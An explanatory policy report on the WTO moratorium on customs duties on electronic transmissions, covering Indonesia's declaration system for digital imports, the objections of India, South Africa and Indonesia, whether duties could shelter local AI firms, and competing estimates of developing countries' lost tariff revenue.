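India and South Africa wrote in 2020 that charging duties on the content of transmissions was technologically feasible. Indonesia is the only country that has tried to build a system to do this, and it took a long time.

Importers of software and other digital goods have had to meet customs obligations in Indonesia since 2006, according to Rajah & Tann's *A new rule requires importers of software or other digital products*. They could not comply because there was no procedure for declaring goods that never pass through a port. Indonesia's Ministry of Finance added heading 99.01 to the tariff in 2018 but did not set a procedure until December 2022, when it issued the regulation *Pengeluaran Barang Impor untuk Dipakai* ("release of imported goods for use"). The regulation took effect in January 2023.

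Indonesia's tariff heading for digital products has five lines: operating systems, application software, multimedia, driver and supporting data (including designs for machinery), and other digital products. The duty on all of them is zero. Indonesia saw no conflict with the moratorium because it read the moratorium as leaving it free to tax the content of transmissions.

The buyer must file an import declaration within 30 days of paying, using the same form as for physical goods. The buyer fills in the sender, invoice, currency, value, tariff line and country of origin, and calculates the amount due. Customs officers skip the cargo manifest, storage rules and physical inspection, and check compliance later by auditing the company's books.

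Importers still faced taxes and paperwork when the duty rate was zero. KPMG's *New customs obligations on import software products and other digital goods* (2023) lists 11 percent import VAT and an advance payment of income tax, at 2.5 percent for buyers with an importer number and 7.5 percent for those without. If the design firm's 100-dollar subscription fell under the heading, the firm would have paid 2.50 or 7.50 dollars of income tax in advance, on top of the VAT, and could have credited the advance against its annual tax bill. With monthly billing, it would also have filed 12 declarations a year. KPMG could not tell whether a company that had already paid VAT on the purchase by another route had to pay it again.

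### Charging a duty on an AI service, step by step

If Indonesia had raised the rate to 10 percent and applied it to AI, customs would have had to answer five questions about each purchase.

Customs officers charge duty by tariff line, so they first need to classify the product. A chatbot subscription might be application software or an "other" digital product, or it might be a service and fall outside the tariff. Indonesia's regulation does not define digital goods much further, and Baker McKenzie's *Indonesia*, a note for importers, warns that officials may interpret the term broadly. With every line at zero, nobody has a reason to dispute the classification. If the lines had different rates, suppliers would relabel their products to get the lowest. The rule is clearer for software that belongs to an imported machine. It takes the machine's classification, so the AI inside an imported camera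 would bear whatever duty the camera bears.

The customs value of a subscription is the amount on the invoice. A metered service is only slightly harder to value, because the bill arrives after use and the declaration follows the payment. Royalties count towards the value if the buyer pays them as a condition of the sale and they relate to the imported goods. Valuation is more difficult when there is no sale. A foreign company that copies its own model to its own data centre in Indonesia may pay nobody, and a model that it sells to no one has no market price. Baker McKenzie mentions free updates, which arrive without an invoice. A supplier that regularly improves its model would send these all year. If a developer gives its weights away, a 10 percent duty on the price would be zero.

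The form asks for the country of origin, which can be hard to determine. Baker McKenzie gives the example of an invoice from a Singapore company for software on a US server. AI makes this harder, because a company might train a model in one country, own it through a second and answer requests from whichever data centre has spare capacity. Origin matters because governments now make promises about these duties to some partners and not to others. Malaysia, Singapore and the United States are among the 23 members that promised in April 2026 not to charge one another, but China is not. If Malaysia charged everyone else, its officers would have to decide whether a Chinese model that a US company runs in Singapore is Chinese, American or Singaporean. African governments have started to work on the problem. Jose reports that members of the African Continental Free Trade Area have promised duty-free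 treatment only for digital products that originate in the area, and an annex to their digital trade protocol deals with the rules of origin.

It is hard to say when an AI service enters a country. A ship arrives on a particular day, but a design firm might send a model thousands of requests in a month, and each answer crosses the border in seconds. Indonesia avoided this problem by counting from the date of payment. That is a sensible solution, but it means a free chatbot never enters the country, however many Indonesians use it.

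Indonesia made the importer responsible for the duty. A company that keeps accounts and has an importer number can manage this, and KPMG thought audits would mostly catch such companies. But Baker McKenzie doubted that a household customer who downloads a program could count as its importer, and no customs service will audit millions of people over 20-dollar subscriptions. A duty that only businesses paid would raise the cost of AI for companies that use it as an input, but not for private users.

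Indonesia told other WTO members in 2023 that importers had raised no complaints about the system, that declarations had increased significantly since January, and that the data would help it support local software companies. But an increase was almost guaranteed, since nobody had been able to file such a declaration before, and WTTL's summary of the presentation gives no figures. The American Chamber of Commerce in Indonesia had also complained in April. Its managing director, Lin Neumann, called the arrangement unnecessarily complex and found it hard to see why the government would write such a rule unless it meant to charge a duty later, according to The Jakarta Post's *New duty on digital products deemed bad for business* (2023).

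The trial shows that a government can make companies declare what they buy online. It shows much less about whether a duty would work, because at a rate of zero a buyer gains little by hiding or misdescribing a purchase. Indonesia may never find out whether a duty would work, because it agreed to suspend the declarations in the same February 2026 agreement in which it promised the United States to drop the heading, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed agreement on reciprocal trade*.

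### When a duty turns into a tax

Indonesia could collect a duty more easily through the buyer's bank, as it now collects VAT. The payment would establish the value and the date, and the duty would reach households as well as companies. Bank collection would not settle classification or origin, because the bank sees who receives the money but not what the buyer bought or where a computer produced it. Andrenelli and López González point out that VAT avoids both questions because it usually has a single rate for everything.

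A government could do this just as simply by charging one flat rate on all payments to foreign digital suppliers, but the charge would then have little in common with a customs duty. Some WTO members doubt that customs duties on electronic transmissions can be charged at the border, and Jose reports a suspicion that in practice they would be internal taxes on digital services. If so, the moratorium never prevented such a charge, and the main obstacle at the WTO would have been the government's national treatment commitments under GATS.

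The line between a duty and a tax matters even more to members now making permanent promises. Singh compared two texts of the e-commerce agreement that 67 members want to add to the WTO rulebook. The 2023 text counted "fees or other charges of any kind" connected with importing as customs duties. Negotiators dropped this from the 2024 text and said instead that the ban does not cover internal taxes. Neither change settles how the agreement would treat a charge that a bank collects inside the country but only foreign suppliers bear. Singh believes the negotiators left that vague on purpose.

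## Why did India, Indonesia and South Africa object?

India, Indonesia and South Africa had three main arguments besides lost revenue. They thought it unfair that a film was subject to duty when imported on a disc but not when downloaded. They wanted to be able to shelter young digital companies from foreign rivals. They also did not want to permanently give up the power to charge these duties before they knew what it was worth. This last argument is the strongest, but it supports short renewals at least as well as it supports ending the moratorium.

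India and South Africa led the campaign against the moratorium. In July 2018 they asked WTO members to re-examine it because electronic commerce had changed so much in twenty years, as Kanth reported in *India-South Africa call for re-examination of e-com tax moratorium* (2018). They submitted joint papers in 2019 and 2020. Indonesia joined them in another submission in 2021, according to a statement by the Permanent Mission of India to the WTO (2022).

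### A disc pays duty and a download does not

If a shop in Durban imports 1,000 film discs at 10 dollars each and the duty is 10 percent, it pays 1,000 dollars in duty. A foreign company can sell the same film online to 1,000 viewers and pay no duty.

The two governments set out a broader version of this complaint in *The E-Commerce Moratorium and Implications for Developing Countries* (2019). Developing countries typically have higher bound rates than rich ones, and they made concessions in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, to keep those rates. As trade moves online, a country's bound rate stays the same but applies to fewer imports. The two governments expected 3D printing to speed this up, because a machine part could then cross the border as a design file. They wrote that if nearly all manufactured goods could travel that way, the moratorium would in effect cut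 the bound rates on those goods to zero.

They were right about discs, but 3D printing is a weaker example. To turn a design file into a machine part, someone in the importing country still has to buy a printer and raw material, both of which can be subject to duty, and the manufacturing takes place there.

A government could also treat discs and downloads equally by abolishing the duty on discs and charging VAT on both. In *E-Commerce Moratorium at WTO*, a 2026 paper from an Indian think tank, Lohani, Kumar and Mishra reply that internal taxes have a different function and cannot replace customs duties. That is true if the purpose is to favour local producers, because they pay VAT too, but then the argument is for protection rather than equal treatment.

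India and South Africa also doubted that other taxes would work, arguing that large platforms are hard to tax. Their example concerned income tax. They said Facebook made huge profits in India but paid very little tax there. In the same paper, they listed Australia, New Zealand, the EU and India itself as places that charge VAT or GST on foreign digital suppliers. They offered the list as evidence that customs duties on transmissions might be feasible, but it is better evidence that governments can tax these sales without customs duties.

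The equal-treatment argument gives little support to a duty on AI services, because they were never sold on taxed discs. The closest older equivalent is a report emailed by a foreign consultant, and customs offices did not charge duty on that either.

### Sheltering young digital companies

In their 2020 paper, India and South Africa called tariffs a "tried and tested policy tool" and argued that all successful economies had first protected their industries. They wanted the option to do the same for digital companies. They cited UN figures showing that seven companies, including Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, held two-thirds of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, while Africa and Latin America together held 1 percent.

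This is the infant-industry argument. A new company has high costs because it is small and inexperienced, so the government shelters it until it can compete. Economists usually attach three conditions. The company's costs must fall enough for it to survive without help, the eventual gain must exceed what the protection cost buyers in the meantime, and private investors must have some reason not to cover the early losses. Many developing countries probably meet the last condition, since investors there have less capital to risk.

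Most economists would still prefer a subsidy to a duty. If a local company needs 110 dollars for a service that foreigners sell for 100, the government can pay it 10 dollars per sale, and buyers still pay 100. If the government instead puts a 10-dollar duty on the foreign service, buyers pay 110 whichever they choose, and some will go without.

A subsidy takes money from the budget, while a duty brings money in. According to Jose, some developing countries consider duties more realistic because many poor countries, unlike rich ones, cannot afford subsidies and large government purchases. A government that could afford a subsidy would therefore have little reason to choose a duty.

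The United States replied at the WTO that only countries with large domestic or regional markets could sustain protected companies. This is a serious problem for most of the countries the three governments hoped to speak for, but less so for India and Indonesia.

Supporters of the moratorium also argued that duties on software would raise costs for every business that uses it. India and South Africa answered that members would not necessarily charge duties on all transmissions. Rashmi Banga, an economist whose revenue estimates the objectors often cite, made the same point in India Business & Trade's *Moratorium on duties for electronic transmissions at the WTO is untenable*. A government could set a zero duty on software that its industry needs and that no local company makes. This works in principle, but officials would have to know which software meets both conditions.

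The two governments cited India's experience with the Information Technology Agreement as evidence that removing duties does damage. Members of this 1996 agreement abolish customs duties on computers and many other electronic goods. In 2000, Indian producers supplied almost 60 percent of the electronics India bought, by value. Their share fell to about 40 percent in 2004–05, when India finished removing its duties, and to about 30 percent by 2015.

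These figures fit the argument but do not prove it. Indians bought far more electronics in 2015 than in 2000, so local output could have grown while its share of the market fell. China also joined the agreement and became the world's largest electronics exporter. Srishti, Mukherjee and Banerjee found in *WTO & E-commerce Moratorium* (2026) that India's exports of services delivered online grew nearly sevenfold between 2005 and 2025. India never protected these exporters with duties on foreign downloads, and cheap imported computers probably helped them.

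### A promise made before the stakes were known

Trade officials use the term "policy space" for what a government remains free to do under its international commitments. The three governments can argue for policy space without wanting a duty today, provided they might want one later and cannot yet judge how likely that is.

India told WTO members in *Work Programme on eCommerce* (Permanent Mission of India, 2019) that nobody could properly assess the moratorium's impact until they agreed what it covered. In *Statement by India* (Permanent Mission of India, 2020), it added that the digital revolution was still unfolding and that members first needed to understand it.

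AI has strengthened this argument. If ministers had made the moratorium permanent in 1998, when downloads were mostly software and a few songs, then on the broad reading their promise would now cover services that could do a large share of a country's office work. Parminder Jeet Singh, founder of the Just Net Coalition, told the East African press in a report republished by Zawya that the real purpose of the moratorium is to stop any country from ever taxing AI at the border. That cannot have been the purpose in 1998, but a permanent promise on the US terms would have had this effect.

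Uncertainty about the future is a good reason to refuse a permanent moratorium, but a much weaker reason to refuse a two-year renewal, because a government that finds a use for the duty can object next time.

Businesses object to short renewals because they want to know the rules in advance. John Bescec, Microsoft's director of customs and trade affairs, said that uncertainty means "hesitation to invest", according to Malay Mail's *India signals openness to 2-year e-commerce moratorium extension* (2026). The uncertainty seems to have done only modest harm. Members renewed the moratorium for short periods for 28 years, yet world exports of digitally delivered services more than doubled between 2017 and 2025, to about 5.25 trillion dollars, as Srishti and colleagues report.

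When others doubted that anyone could charge the duty, India and South Africa replied that members would have had no reason to ban it if it were impossible. This is a fair point against those who called the duty unworkable and also called the moratorium essential. But a ban can still be useful if governments could charge the duty and would lose more than they gained by charging it.

Lohani and colleagues accuse supporters of another inconsistency. They say supporters count only digitizable goods when estimating the lost revenue, which makes the loss look small, but include services and data flows when describing the benefits, which makes the moratorium look essential.

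### Where the three governments differed

Indonesia had less reason than the others to complain about discs and downloads because it read the moratorium as already allowing duty on a downloaded film. This matched its 1995 customs act, which treats intangible goods entering the country as imports, according to the university blog Indonesia at Melbourne. Indonesia wanted to protect its freedom to charge such duties, and it also wanted to collect statistics on digital imports. Askolani, the head of its customs service, argued that governments must be free to impose tariffs as the digital world changes, TechCentral reported.

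Indonesia was also more willing to negotiate outside the full membership. Monicken reported in *Indonesia joins WTO e-commerce talks despite opposition to permanent moratorium* (2019) that it joined a group of members negotiating electronic commerce rules while still opposing a permanent moratorium. India refused to join, mainly because these talks bypassed the WTO's consensus procedure.

South Africa put more weight on industrial policy. It told other members that, without a period of protection, young companies risked being driven out by global competitors before they could mature.

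India had the most to lose from duties abroad. It exported about 328 billion dollars of digitally delivered services in 2025, more than any country except the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. It has had a surplus in this trade every year since 2005. Foreign companies run more than 2,100 technology and service centres in India, with nearly 100 billion dollars of revenue. Srishti and colleagues therefore think India gains more from duty-free trade than it loses as an importer, and they fear other countries would respond to Indian duties with their own. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, has always supported the moratorium.

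Lohani and colleagues fall back on the argument that customs duties apply only to goods. If so, the moratorium's lapse does not expose Indian programmers to duties abroad, but it also does not let India charge duties on foreign chatbot subscriptions. India can hardly use this argument to reassure its exporters while defending its power to charge duties on AI services.

The danger to India's exports is probably small for now, but India has little treaty protection if a country does charge such a duty. Srishti and colleagues point out that India's trade agreements with the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the EU include chapters on digital trade but no promise to keep transmissions duty-free. The United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Switzerland, which are among India's largest customers for these services, have made that promise to one another but not to India.

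### How the objectors softened

The Indian government changed its position within a week. On Thursday 26 March, commerce minister Piyush Goyal told the Yaoundé conference that extending the moratorium needed "careful reconsideration". Late on Friday, Indian officials told other members they could accept two years, according to diplomats cited by Malay Mail. By the end of the conference, India had accepted a much longer extension. The Week's *Extension WTO e-comm duty moratorium for longer period to give certainty* (2026) reports that Goyal defended this on 2 April, saying a longer period would let businesses plan. Supporters of a permanent moratorium had made the same argument for years.

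Goyal attached a condition, in line with India's earlier bargaining: the TRIPS moratorium had to last just as long.

According to the South Centre, India and Indonesia proposed a decision that would have let the moratorium end in March 2024. This conflicts with the claim by Srishti and colleagues that India always supported the temporary moratorium and opposed only a permanent one. Critics in India saw a reversal. The Wire's *Is India Still the Voice of the Global South* concluded that New Delhi appeared to have abandoned a position it had defended for years.

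The brief by Srishti and colleagues is a sign of changing opinion. Srishti works in India's commerce ministry and co-author Banerjee heads the Centre for WTO Studies, though they write in a personal capacity. In 2020, India and South Africa used the centre's electronics figures to show the harm of removing tariffs. Six years later, its head co-wrote a case for duty-free digital trade. The brief also notes that India had already cut its customs duties on a range of digital products to zero, so it was not using much of the protection it had defended.

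South Africa also stopped insisting on the expiry date, and Indonesia's position had changed even more. In 2024 Indonesia's government said that the moratorium would not continue beyond 2026 and that foreign technology companies would then lose a tax break, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI to claw back right to tax imported digital goods in 2026* (2024).

Before the Yaoundé conference, Indonesia's trade minister asked only for a thorough discussion of the moratorium's future, according to Antara's *Indonesia to push for WTO reform at Cameroon ministerial conference*, and Indonesia was silent at the conference itself. Lohani and colleagues suggest that its new trade agreement with the United States may oblige it to support the moratorium. The moratorium ended when Indonesia had said it would, but a month earlier Indonesia had promised to delete the tariff lines it had created to use once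 it ended.

### Developing countries on the other side

Many developing countries never shared these objections. Lohani and colleagues list China, Chile, Singapore, South Korea, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the supporters of a permanent moratorium. Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Paraguay co-sponsored the US proposal. Some of these countries sell digital services themselves. Others have markets too small to support a protected local industry, so a duty would mainly raise prices for their own businesses.

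African governments were divided. Uganda's trade minister, Wilson Mbadi, said some backed the US position but most opposed it. Nigeria, Cameroon, Mauritius, The Gambia and Côte d'Ivoire joined the group that is putting the plurilateral e-commerce agreement into effect. Kenya had taken part in the talks but stayed out, as did Morocco, Egypt and Tunisia. This surprised Mbadi, who thought their better infrastructure gave them more to gain. He wanted Africa to concentrate on trade within the continent.

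Business groups lobbied for renewal too. The Initiative for a Digital Africa (2026), a network of organisations, asked ministers to make both the moratorium and the work programme permanent. A US technology lobby hosts the network's letter, so the letter is weak evidence of what African companies in general want.

In *The risk taxing electronic transmissions poses to Africa's digital future*, the International Chamber of Commerce describes DAPT, a Nigerian company with 15 core staff that helps more than 70 others comply with data-protection law. DAPT depends on data exchanges across borders or tools hosted abroad for 90 percent of its services. The chamber campaigns for the moratorium and chose this case, but many companies depend on foreign software as DAPT does.

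### Would a shelter work for AI?

A company that wants to train its own AI model needs computing power, data and paying customers. A duty on foreign AI services would directly help it get customers, but not computing power or data.

A local AI company would still have to buy its chips abroad or rent computing power, and a customs duty would make neither cheaper. Data may be the company's best advantage, especially in languages that foreign developers neglect, but a duty would not create it. A 10 percent duty would let the company charge up to 10 percent more than a foreign rival for an equally good product. If the foreign product is much better, most buyers will pay the duty. Free chatbots would face no duty.

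The size of the market matters even more than the duty rate. Suppose a local company spends 50 million dollars to train a model and sells subscriptions at 20 dollars a month. A 10 percent duty on its foreign rivals lets it charge 2 dollars more. With 100,000 subscribers, the increase brings in 2.4 million dollars a year, less than a twentieth of the training cost. With 10 million subscribers, it brings in 240 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a duty might help a model developer in India and do almost nothing for one in Uganda.

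Many local AI companies do not train large models and instead build products on somebody else's. Imagine a company in Jakarta that sells an assistant for drafting contracts at 100 dollars a month. It pays 30 dollars of this to a foreign supplier for calls to a model and has 70 dollars left for its own work and profit. A foreign rival sells a similar assistant at the same price. If foreign sellers pass on a 10 percent duty in full, the result depends on what the government charges it on:

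| What bears the 10 percent duty | Cost of model calls | Price the Jakarta company can charge | What it has left | Is a local model developer sheltered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 dollars | 100 dollars | 70 dollars | No |
| Model calls and finished assistants | 33 dollars | 110 dollars | 77 dollars | Yes |
| Finished assistants only | 30 dollars | 110 dollars | 80 dollars | No |
| Model calls only | 33 dollars | 100 dollars | 67 dollars | Yes |

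The effective rate of protection is the percentage change in what the company has left. It is 10 percent, 14 percent and minus 4 percent for the three duties. Banga's advice to exempt inputs would mean putting duties only on finished assistants, which is best for the Jakarta company but leaves a local model developer unprotected. A government that wants a national model would have to put duties on model calls, which would raise costs for the companies that build on them.

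If the Jakarta company also sells its assistant in Malaysia, it has to match the foreign price there. With a duty on model calls, it would keep only 67 dollars on each sale, unless Indonesia refunded the duty.

Past attempts to protect digital industries have had mixed results. Brazil reserved its small-computer market for local companies from 1984. These companies learned to make the machines, but buyers paid more for computers that lagged behind foreign ones, and the government abandoned the policy in the early 1990s.

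India did better with mobile phones. It raised the duty on imported phones to 20 percent by 2018 and began paying manufacturers production subsidies in 2020. Companies now assemble most of the phones sold in India locally, and exports have grown quickly. The subsidies make the effect of the duty hard to isolate, and poorer governments say they cannot afford such subsidies. Foreign companies do much of the assembly, and a duty on AI might similarly bring foreign data centres into a country without producing a local developer.

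China is the most successful case of protecting domestic digital companies. It blocked Google, Facebook and other foreign platforms, and its own companies grew into some of the world's largest. Several now develop leading AI models. They also had a huge home market, many engineers and state support. China relied on bans and licences, which can keep a rival out altogether, while a 10 percent duty only makes the rival's services more expensive. In 2024, according to the South Centre, China was among the members that wanted the moratorium to continue.

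## How much revenue did developing countries lose?

Around 2020, developing countries were probably losing between 1 and 4 billion dollars a year in customs duties on films, music, books, games and software that had moved online. Opponents of the moratorium usually quote 10 billion dollars a year, which is higher mainly because it is calculated as if governments would have charged the highest duties their WTO commitments allow. Even a total loss of 10 billion would have been small for most treasuries, though it mattered more for a few countries, such as Malawi.

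Jose separates two kinds of loss. Governments no longer collect duty on a book when readers buy the electronic version instead. They also collect nothing on digital services that never crossed a border in physical form, and she thinks this potential revenue is the larger concern. Almost all published estimates cover only the first kind.

### Estimating the duty on goods that never arrived

Customs offices record discs and books but not downloads, so economists have to infer how much trade has moved online. The usual method comes from UNCTAD (2019), the UN's trade and development body, in a paper by its economist Rashmi Banga called *Growing Trade in Electronic Transmissions*. She projected what physical imports would have been if the old trend had continued, and treated the shortfall as online imports:

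lost duty = duty rate × (projected physical imports − actual physical imports)

The country's total is the sum of this over every product on a list.

Suppose a country's imports of film discs were on course to reach 200 million dollars, but only 60 million dollars' worth arrived. By this method, the other 140 million moved online. The estimated revenue loss is four times as large at the country's bound rate of 40 percent (56 million dollars) as at the 10 percent rate it actually applies (14 million).

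Banga listed 49 digitizable goods. World imports of these goods grew by about 8 percent a year from 1998 to 2010. She assumed they would have kept growing at that rate, which gave 255 billion dollars for 2017. Actual imports were 116 billion, so she put online imports at 139 billion.

Earlier researchers had no such projection. Schuknecht and Pérez-Esteve, in *A quantitative assessment of electronic commerce* (1999), looked at the duties countries were collecting on similar physical goods. They assumed all this trade would move online, which makes their result an upper limit, as the WTO's *Literature review on studies analysing the customs revenue implications* explains. The WTO Secretariat updated the estimate in 2016.

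Banga updated her estimate in a 2022 South Centre paper, also called *WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions*. The OECD's main estimate comes from *Understanding the potential scope, definition and impact of the WTO e-commerce Moratorium* (Andrenelli and López González, 2023).

| Study | Products | Trade data | Duty rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuknecht and Pérez-Esteve, 1999 | Films, printed matter, games, software, recordings | 1996 | Applied | About 850 million dollars a year worldwide; under 1 percent of tariff revenue in most countries |
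| WTO Secretariat, 2016 | 30 goods | 2014 | Applied | About 0.8 billion dollars a year worldwide; 0.26 percent of customs revenue |
| UNCTAD, 2019 | 49 goods | 2017 | Bound | 10.1 billion dollars a year for 59 developing countries |
| | | | Applied | 5.2 billion dollars a year for the same countries |
| Banga for the South Centre, 2022 | The same 49 goods | 2017–2020 | Bound | 56 billion dollars over four years for 90 countries |
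| | | | Applied | 26.6 billion dollars over four years for the same countries |
| Andrenelli and López González, 2023 | A list combining the WTO's and UNCTAD's | 2021 or latest | Applied | 1.3 billion dollars a year worldwide; on average 0.68 percent of customs revenue and 0.1 percent of government revenue |

The 59 countries do not include the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest. UNCTAD estimated that the least developed countries lost another 1.5 billion dollars a year at bound rates.

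### From 10 billion dollars to 1 billion

The largest estimates include duties that governments had not lost. UNCTAD reached 10.1 billion dollars by applying the average bound rate of 12.6 percent to 80 billion dollars of imports, but only an estimated 52 billion of that was online trade. The other 28 billion arrived physically in 2017, and governments could still charge duty on it. In the film example, the same method would apply the 40 percent duty to the full 200 million dollars and give a loss of 80 million instead of 56 million.

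Counting the physical goods makes sense for forecasting what governments would lose if all this trade eventually moved online, but not for the 2022 paper's claim that developing countries had already lost 56 billion dollars. Applying the same rates only to online imports gives a four-year total of about 43 billion dollars.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the duty rate, other trade commitments and assumed import growth. The table shows the effect of changing each one separately, for developing and least developed countries together.

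| What the estimate counts | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Bound rates on physical and online imports | 11.6 |
| Bound rates on online imports only | 7.9 |
| Applied rates on online imports only | 3.7 |
| The same, without imports that other commitments already protect from duty | About 2.5 |
| Andrenelli and López González's own estimate, without high-income countries | 1.1 |

The first three rows use UNCTAD's data for 2017. The fourth is a rough adjustment, and the last covers a slightly different group of countries in a later year. The comparison therefore shows only roughly how much each choice matters.

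### Which duty rate would governments have charged?

UNCTAD argues for using bound rates because a member can raise its duties to that level at any time, and because members negotiate over bound rates at the WTO. Bound rates are a reasonable measure of the legal right a country gave up, but a poor forecast of revenue. For decades, governments could have charged bound rates on discs and books, but they mostly charged much less. Least developed countries had an average bound rate of 50.3 percent on these products and an average applied rate of 11.5 percent.

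The method also assumes that duties don't affect how much buyers import. Bound rates averaged 92 percent in Rwanda and 80 percent in Nigeria. A duty that nearly doubled the price of a film would drive away many customers or push them towards piracy.

Andrenelli and López González estimated that if countries extended their existing duties on digitizable goods to digital services, low-income countries would import 32 percent less of those services. The duties would then raise about a third less than if imports stayed the same. Their own revenue estimate doesn't account for this drop, so it too may be somewhat high.

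On the other hand, all these estimates leave out customs surcharges, such as stamp taxes and import licence fees, which many countries add to the duty. UNCTAD cites an older finding that these surcharges averaged 8.7 percent in developing countries. If a government would have charged them on downloads at that rate, its loss would be more than double the estimate at the average applied rate of 6.5 percent. Banga also cites 23 percent for all additional duties and taxes, but much of that is internal tax such as VAT, which the moratorium did not cover.

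### How much trade really moved online?

The 8 percent growth rate affects the revenue estimate as much as the duty rate does. Imports of all goods grew by only 1.08 percent a year between 2011 and 2017, according to UNCTAD. If imports of digitizable goods had grown at that rate after 2010, they would have reached about 160 billion dollars in 2017. Banga's method would then give 44 billion dollars of online imports, compared with 139 billion at 8 percent growth.

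Banga calls her growth rate conservative, since Netflix's revenue grew by an average of 37 percent a year over the same period and music streaming revenue by 50 percent. South Africa's ambassador to the WTO made the same point in defence of the estimate, Third World Economics reported. But Netflix and music streaming both started small, and their sales include domestic customers. Their fast growth shows that people moved online, but not how much they would otherwise have spent on imported discs.

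In *The Economic Losses from Ending the WTO Moratorium on Electronic Transmissions* (2019), the think tank economists Lee-Makiyama and Gopalakrishnan compared UNCTAD's method to asking how many candles the world would have traded without electricity. They argued that UNCTAD had overestimated the trade by 10 to 20 times. They said its method implied 25 billion dollars of cross-border trade in music and film, while total online sales of such content were only 6 billion. Their 6 billion figure looks much too low, though, since Netflix alone had revenue of more than 11 billion dollars in 2017.

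Their argument about prices is stronger. A $10 monthly subscription replaces many discs that cost $15 each, so spending can fall even when people listen to far more music. Banga replied, in *Modelling Impact of Moratorium on Electronic Transmissions using CGE* (2019), that lower prices should lead to more imports. Lower prices probably do increase the number of songs and films imported, but governments charge most duties on value.

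Andrenelli and López González estimated growth separately for each country. They assumed that a country's demand for digital content grew as fast as its imports of phones, computers, smart televisions, headphones and similar devices, then subtracted the digitizable goods that still arrived physically. This captures differences between countries that a single 8 percent growth rate misses. In many poorer countries, physical imports of books and other digitizable goods were still growing, so governments were still collecting duty on them.

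Phone imports are also an imperfect guide to spending on digital content. A country where people are buying their first smartphones may import many more phones without spending much on foreign films. In a rich country where most people already own one, spending on content can rise while phone imports stay flat. The method could therefore overstate the loss in some poor countries and understate it in rich ones.

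### Imports that were already free of duty

Banga assumed that only the moratorium stopped governments from charging a duty. Andrenelli and López González also counted other commitments, mainly trade agreements that set preferential duties or ban duties on electronic transmissions. They found that countries could, on average, have charged duty on 67 percent of their imports of digitizable goods without breaking those other commitments. In low-income countries, which have fewer such agreements, the share was 88 percent.

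The WTO lets members charge duty on the value of a software disc alone and ignore the value of the software on it. Content makes up about 80 percent of the value of recorded discs. A 10 percent duty on a 100-dollar software disc would therefore raise 10 dollars in a country that taxes the full value and about 2 dollars in a country that taxes only the disc. The second country loses only about 2 dollars when a customer downloads the software instead.

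In the film example, suppose a third of the 140 million dollars of online imports came from countries that already had a duty-free promise. At an applied rate of 10 percent, the loss caused by the moratorium would fall from 14 million dollars to about 9.3 million.

### The product list

World imports of the 30 goods on the WTO Secretariat's list were 94 billion dollars in 2014. For the 49 goods on UNCTAD's list, the figure was 128 billion, about a third more. UNCTAD's additions include photographic film and smart cards, which are plausible, and playing cards, which are less so. The choice of list explains little of the gap between UNCTAD's and the OECD's estimates, because Andrenelli and López González combined both lists for the OECD.

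Adding services makes a much bigger difference. *Costs and Benefits of New Disciplines on Electronic Commerce* (Serafica, Quimba and Cuenca, 2020) estimates that the duty the Philippines lost on digitizable goods alone equaled 0.10 percent of national government revenue at applied rates and 0.65 percent at bound rates. With broader definitions of electronic transmissions, the estimate at applied rates rises to between 0.59 and 1.38 percent. The definition, which members never agreed on, could therefore matter even more than the choice between bound and applied rates.

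### What should the loss be compared with?

Supporters of the moratorium usually compare the loss with total government revenue, which makes it look tiny. Andrenelli and López González calculate that even UNCTAD's estimate at bound rates equals 0.23 percent of developing countries' government revenue.

Public Citizen, a US advocacy group, objects to this comparison in *Understanding the Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions*, its reply to a 2023 report by the WTO and four other international bodies. It argues that the losses should be compared with tariff revenue, which developing countries depend on far more than rich ones do.

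That is a fair point, because a finance ministry that has trouble collecting income tax may care a great deal about customs revenue. But the OECD's estimate on that basis is still below 1 percent, at 0.68 percent. This slightly understates the share, because Andrenelli and López González divided the loss by what countries would collect if they charged their standard duty on all imports. Trade preferences and exemptions make real customs revenue lower, so the loss would be a larger share of it.

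A country that depends on customs duties didn't necessarily lose much revenue on downloads. Togo gets about a fifth of its tax revenue from import duties, but Andrenelli and López González estimate its loss from the moratorium at 0.04 percent of government revenue. Most of Togo's duties come from goods that can't be downloaded.

### The countries with the most at stake

Losses vary widely between countries. UNCTAD's estimates for six of them in 2017 include duties on both physical and online imports. The last column uses the lowest duty rate available to each supplier, including preferential rates under trade agreements.

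| Country | Loss at bound rates, million dollars | Loss at the rates suppliers actually faced, million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1,866 | 123 |
| Thailand | 1,745 | 301 |
| Nigeria | 581 | 86 |
| India | 497 | 467 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 41 |
| South Africa | 37 | 25 |

The figures for India, Indonesia and South Africa are the same at bound rates as at standard applied rates, probably because UNCTAD used applied rates where it had no bound rates.

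Mexico has the largest estimated loss, but it co-sponsored the US proposal to make the moratorium permanent. It had already promised in its 2018 trade agreement with the United States and Canada not to charge duties on digital products, so it could not have collected them from most of its main suppliers. In the 2022 paper, Mexico, Thailand, India and Nigeria account for about three-fifths of the estimated loss at bound rates among the 56 countries with individual estimates.

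Indonesia and South Africa had little revenue at stake on these goods. UNCTAD estimated the online part of their 2017 losses at about $28 million for Indonesia and $13 million for South Africa. Banga later estimated 2020 losses of $112 million for Indonesia and, for South Africa, $212 million at bound rates or $44 million at applied rates. Even Banga's figures, which include physical imports, are too small to explain why the two governments campaigned for years. Their arguments about industrial policy and freedom to act in the future probably mattered more.

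Smaller countries have the most to lose relative to their budgets. Andrenelli and López González estimated that Malawi and Mongolia each lost the equivalent of 22 percent of their potential customs revenue, followed by Sri Lanka at 6 percent. The loss was about 2 percent of government revenue in Malawi and 3.6 percent in Mongolia. The estimates for these two countries are so far above the rest that the link to phone imports may have exaggerated them, but Banga's method also gives Malawi a large loss. The estimate was zero for 34 of the 171 countries.

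The trade economist Simon Evenett had argued that most governments could make up for the loss with slightly faster growth in domestic taxes. He calculated that only a few countries, including Fiji and Malawi, would have needed a noticeable increase. In the 2022 paper, Banga replied that raising domestic taxes was unrealistic during a pandemic and a food crisis, and that it was unfair to charge citizens more so that exporters of films and games could earn higher profits. Whether a duty is fairer depends on who pays it, since Netflix could add the duty to the price it charges citizens of Malawi.

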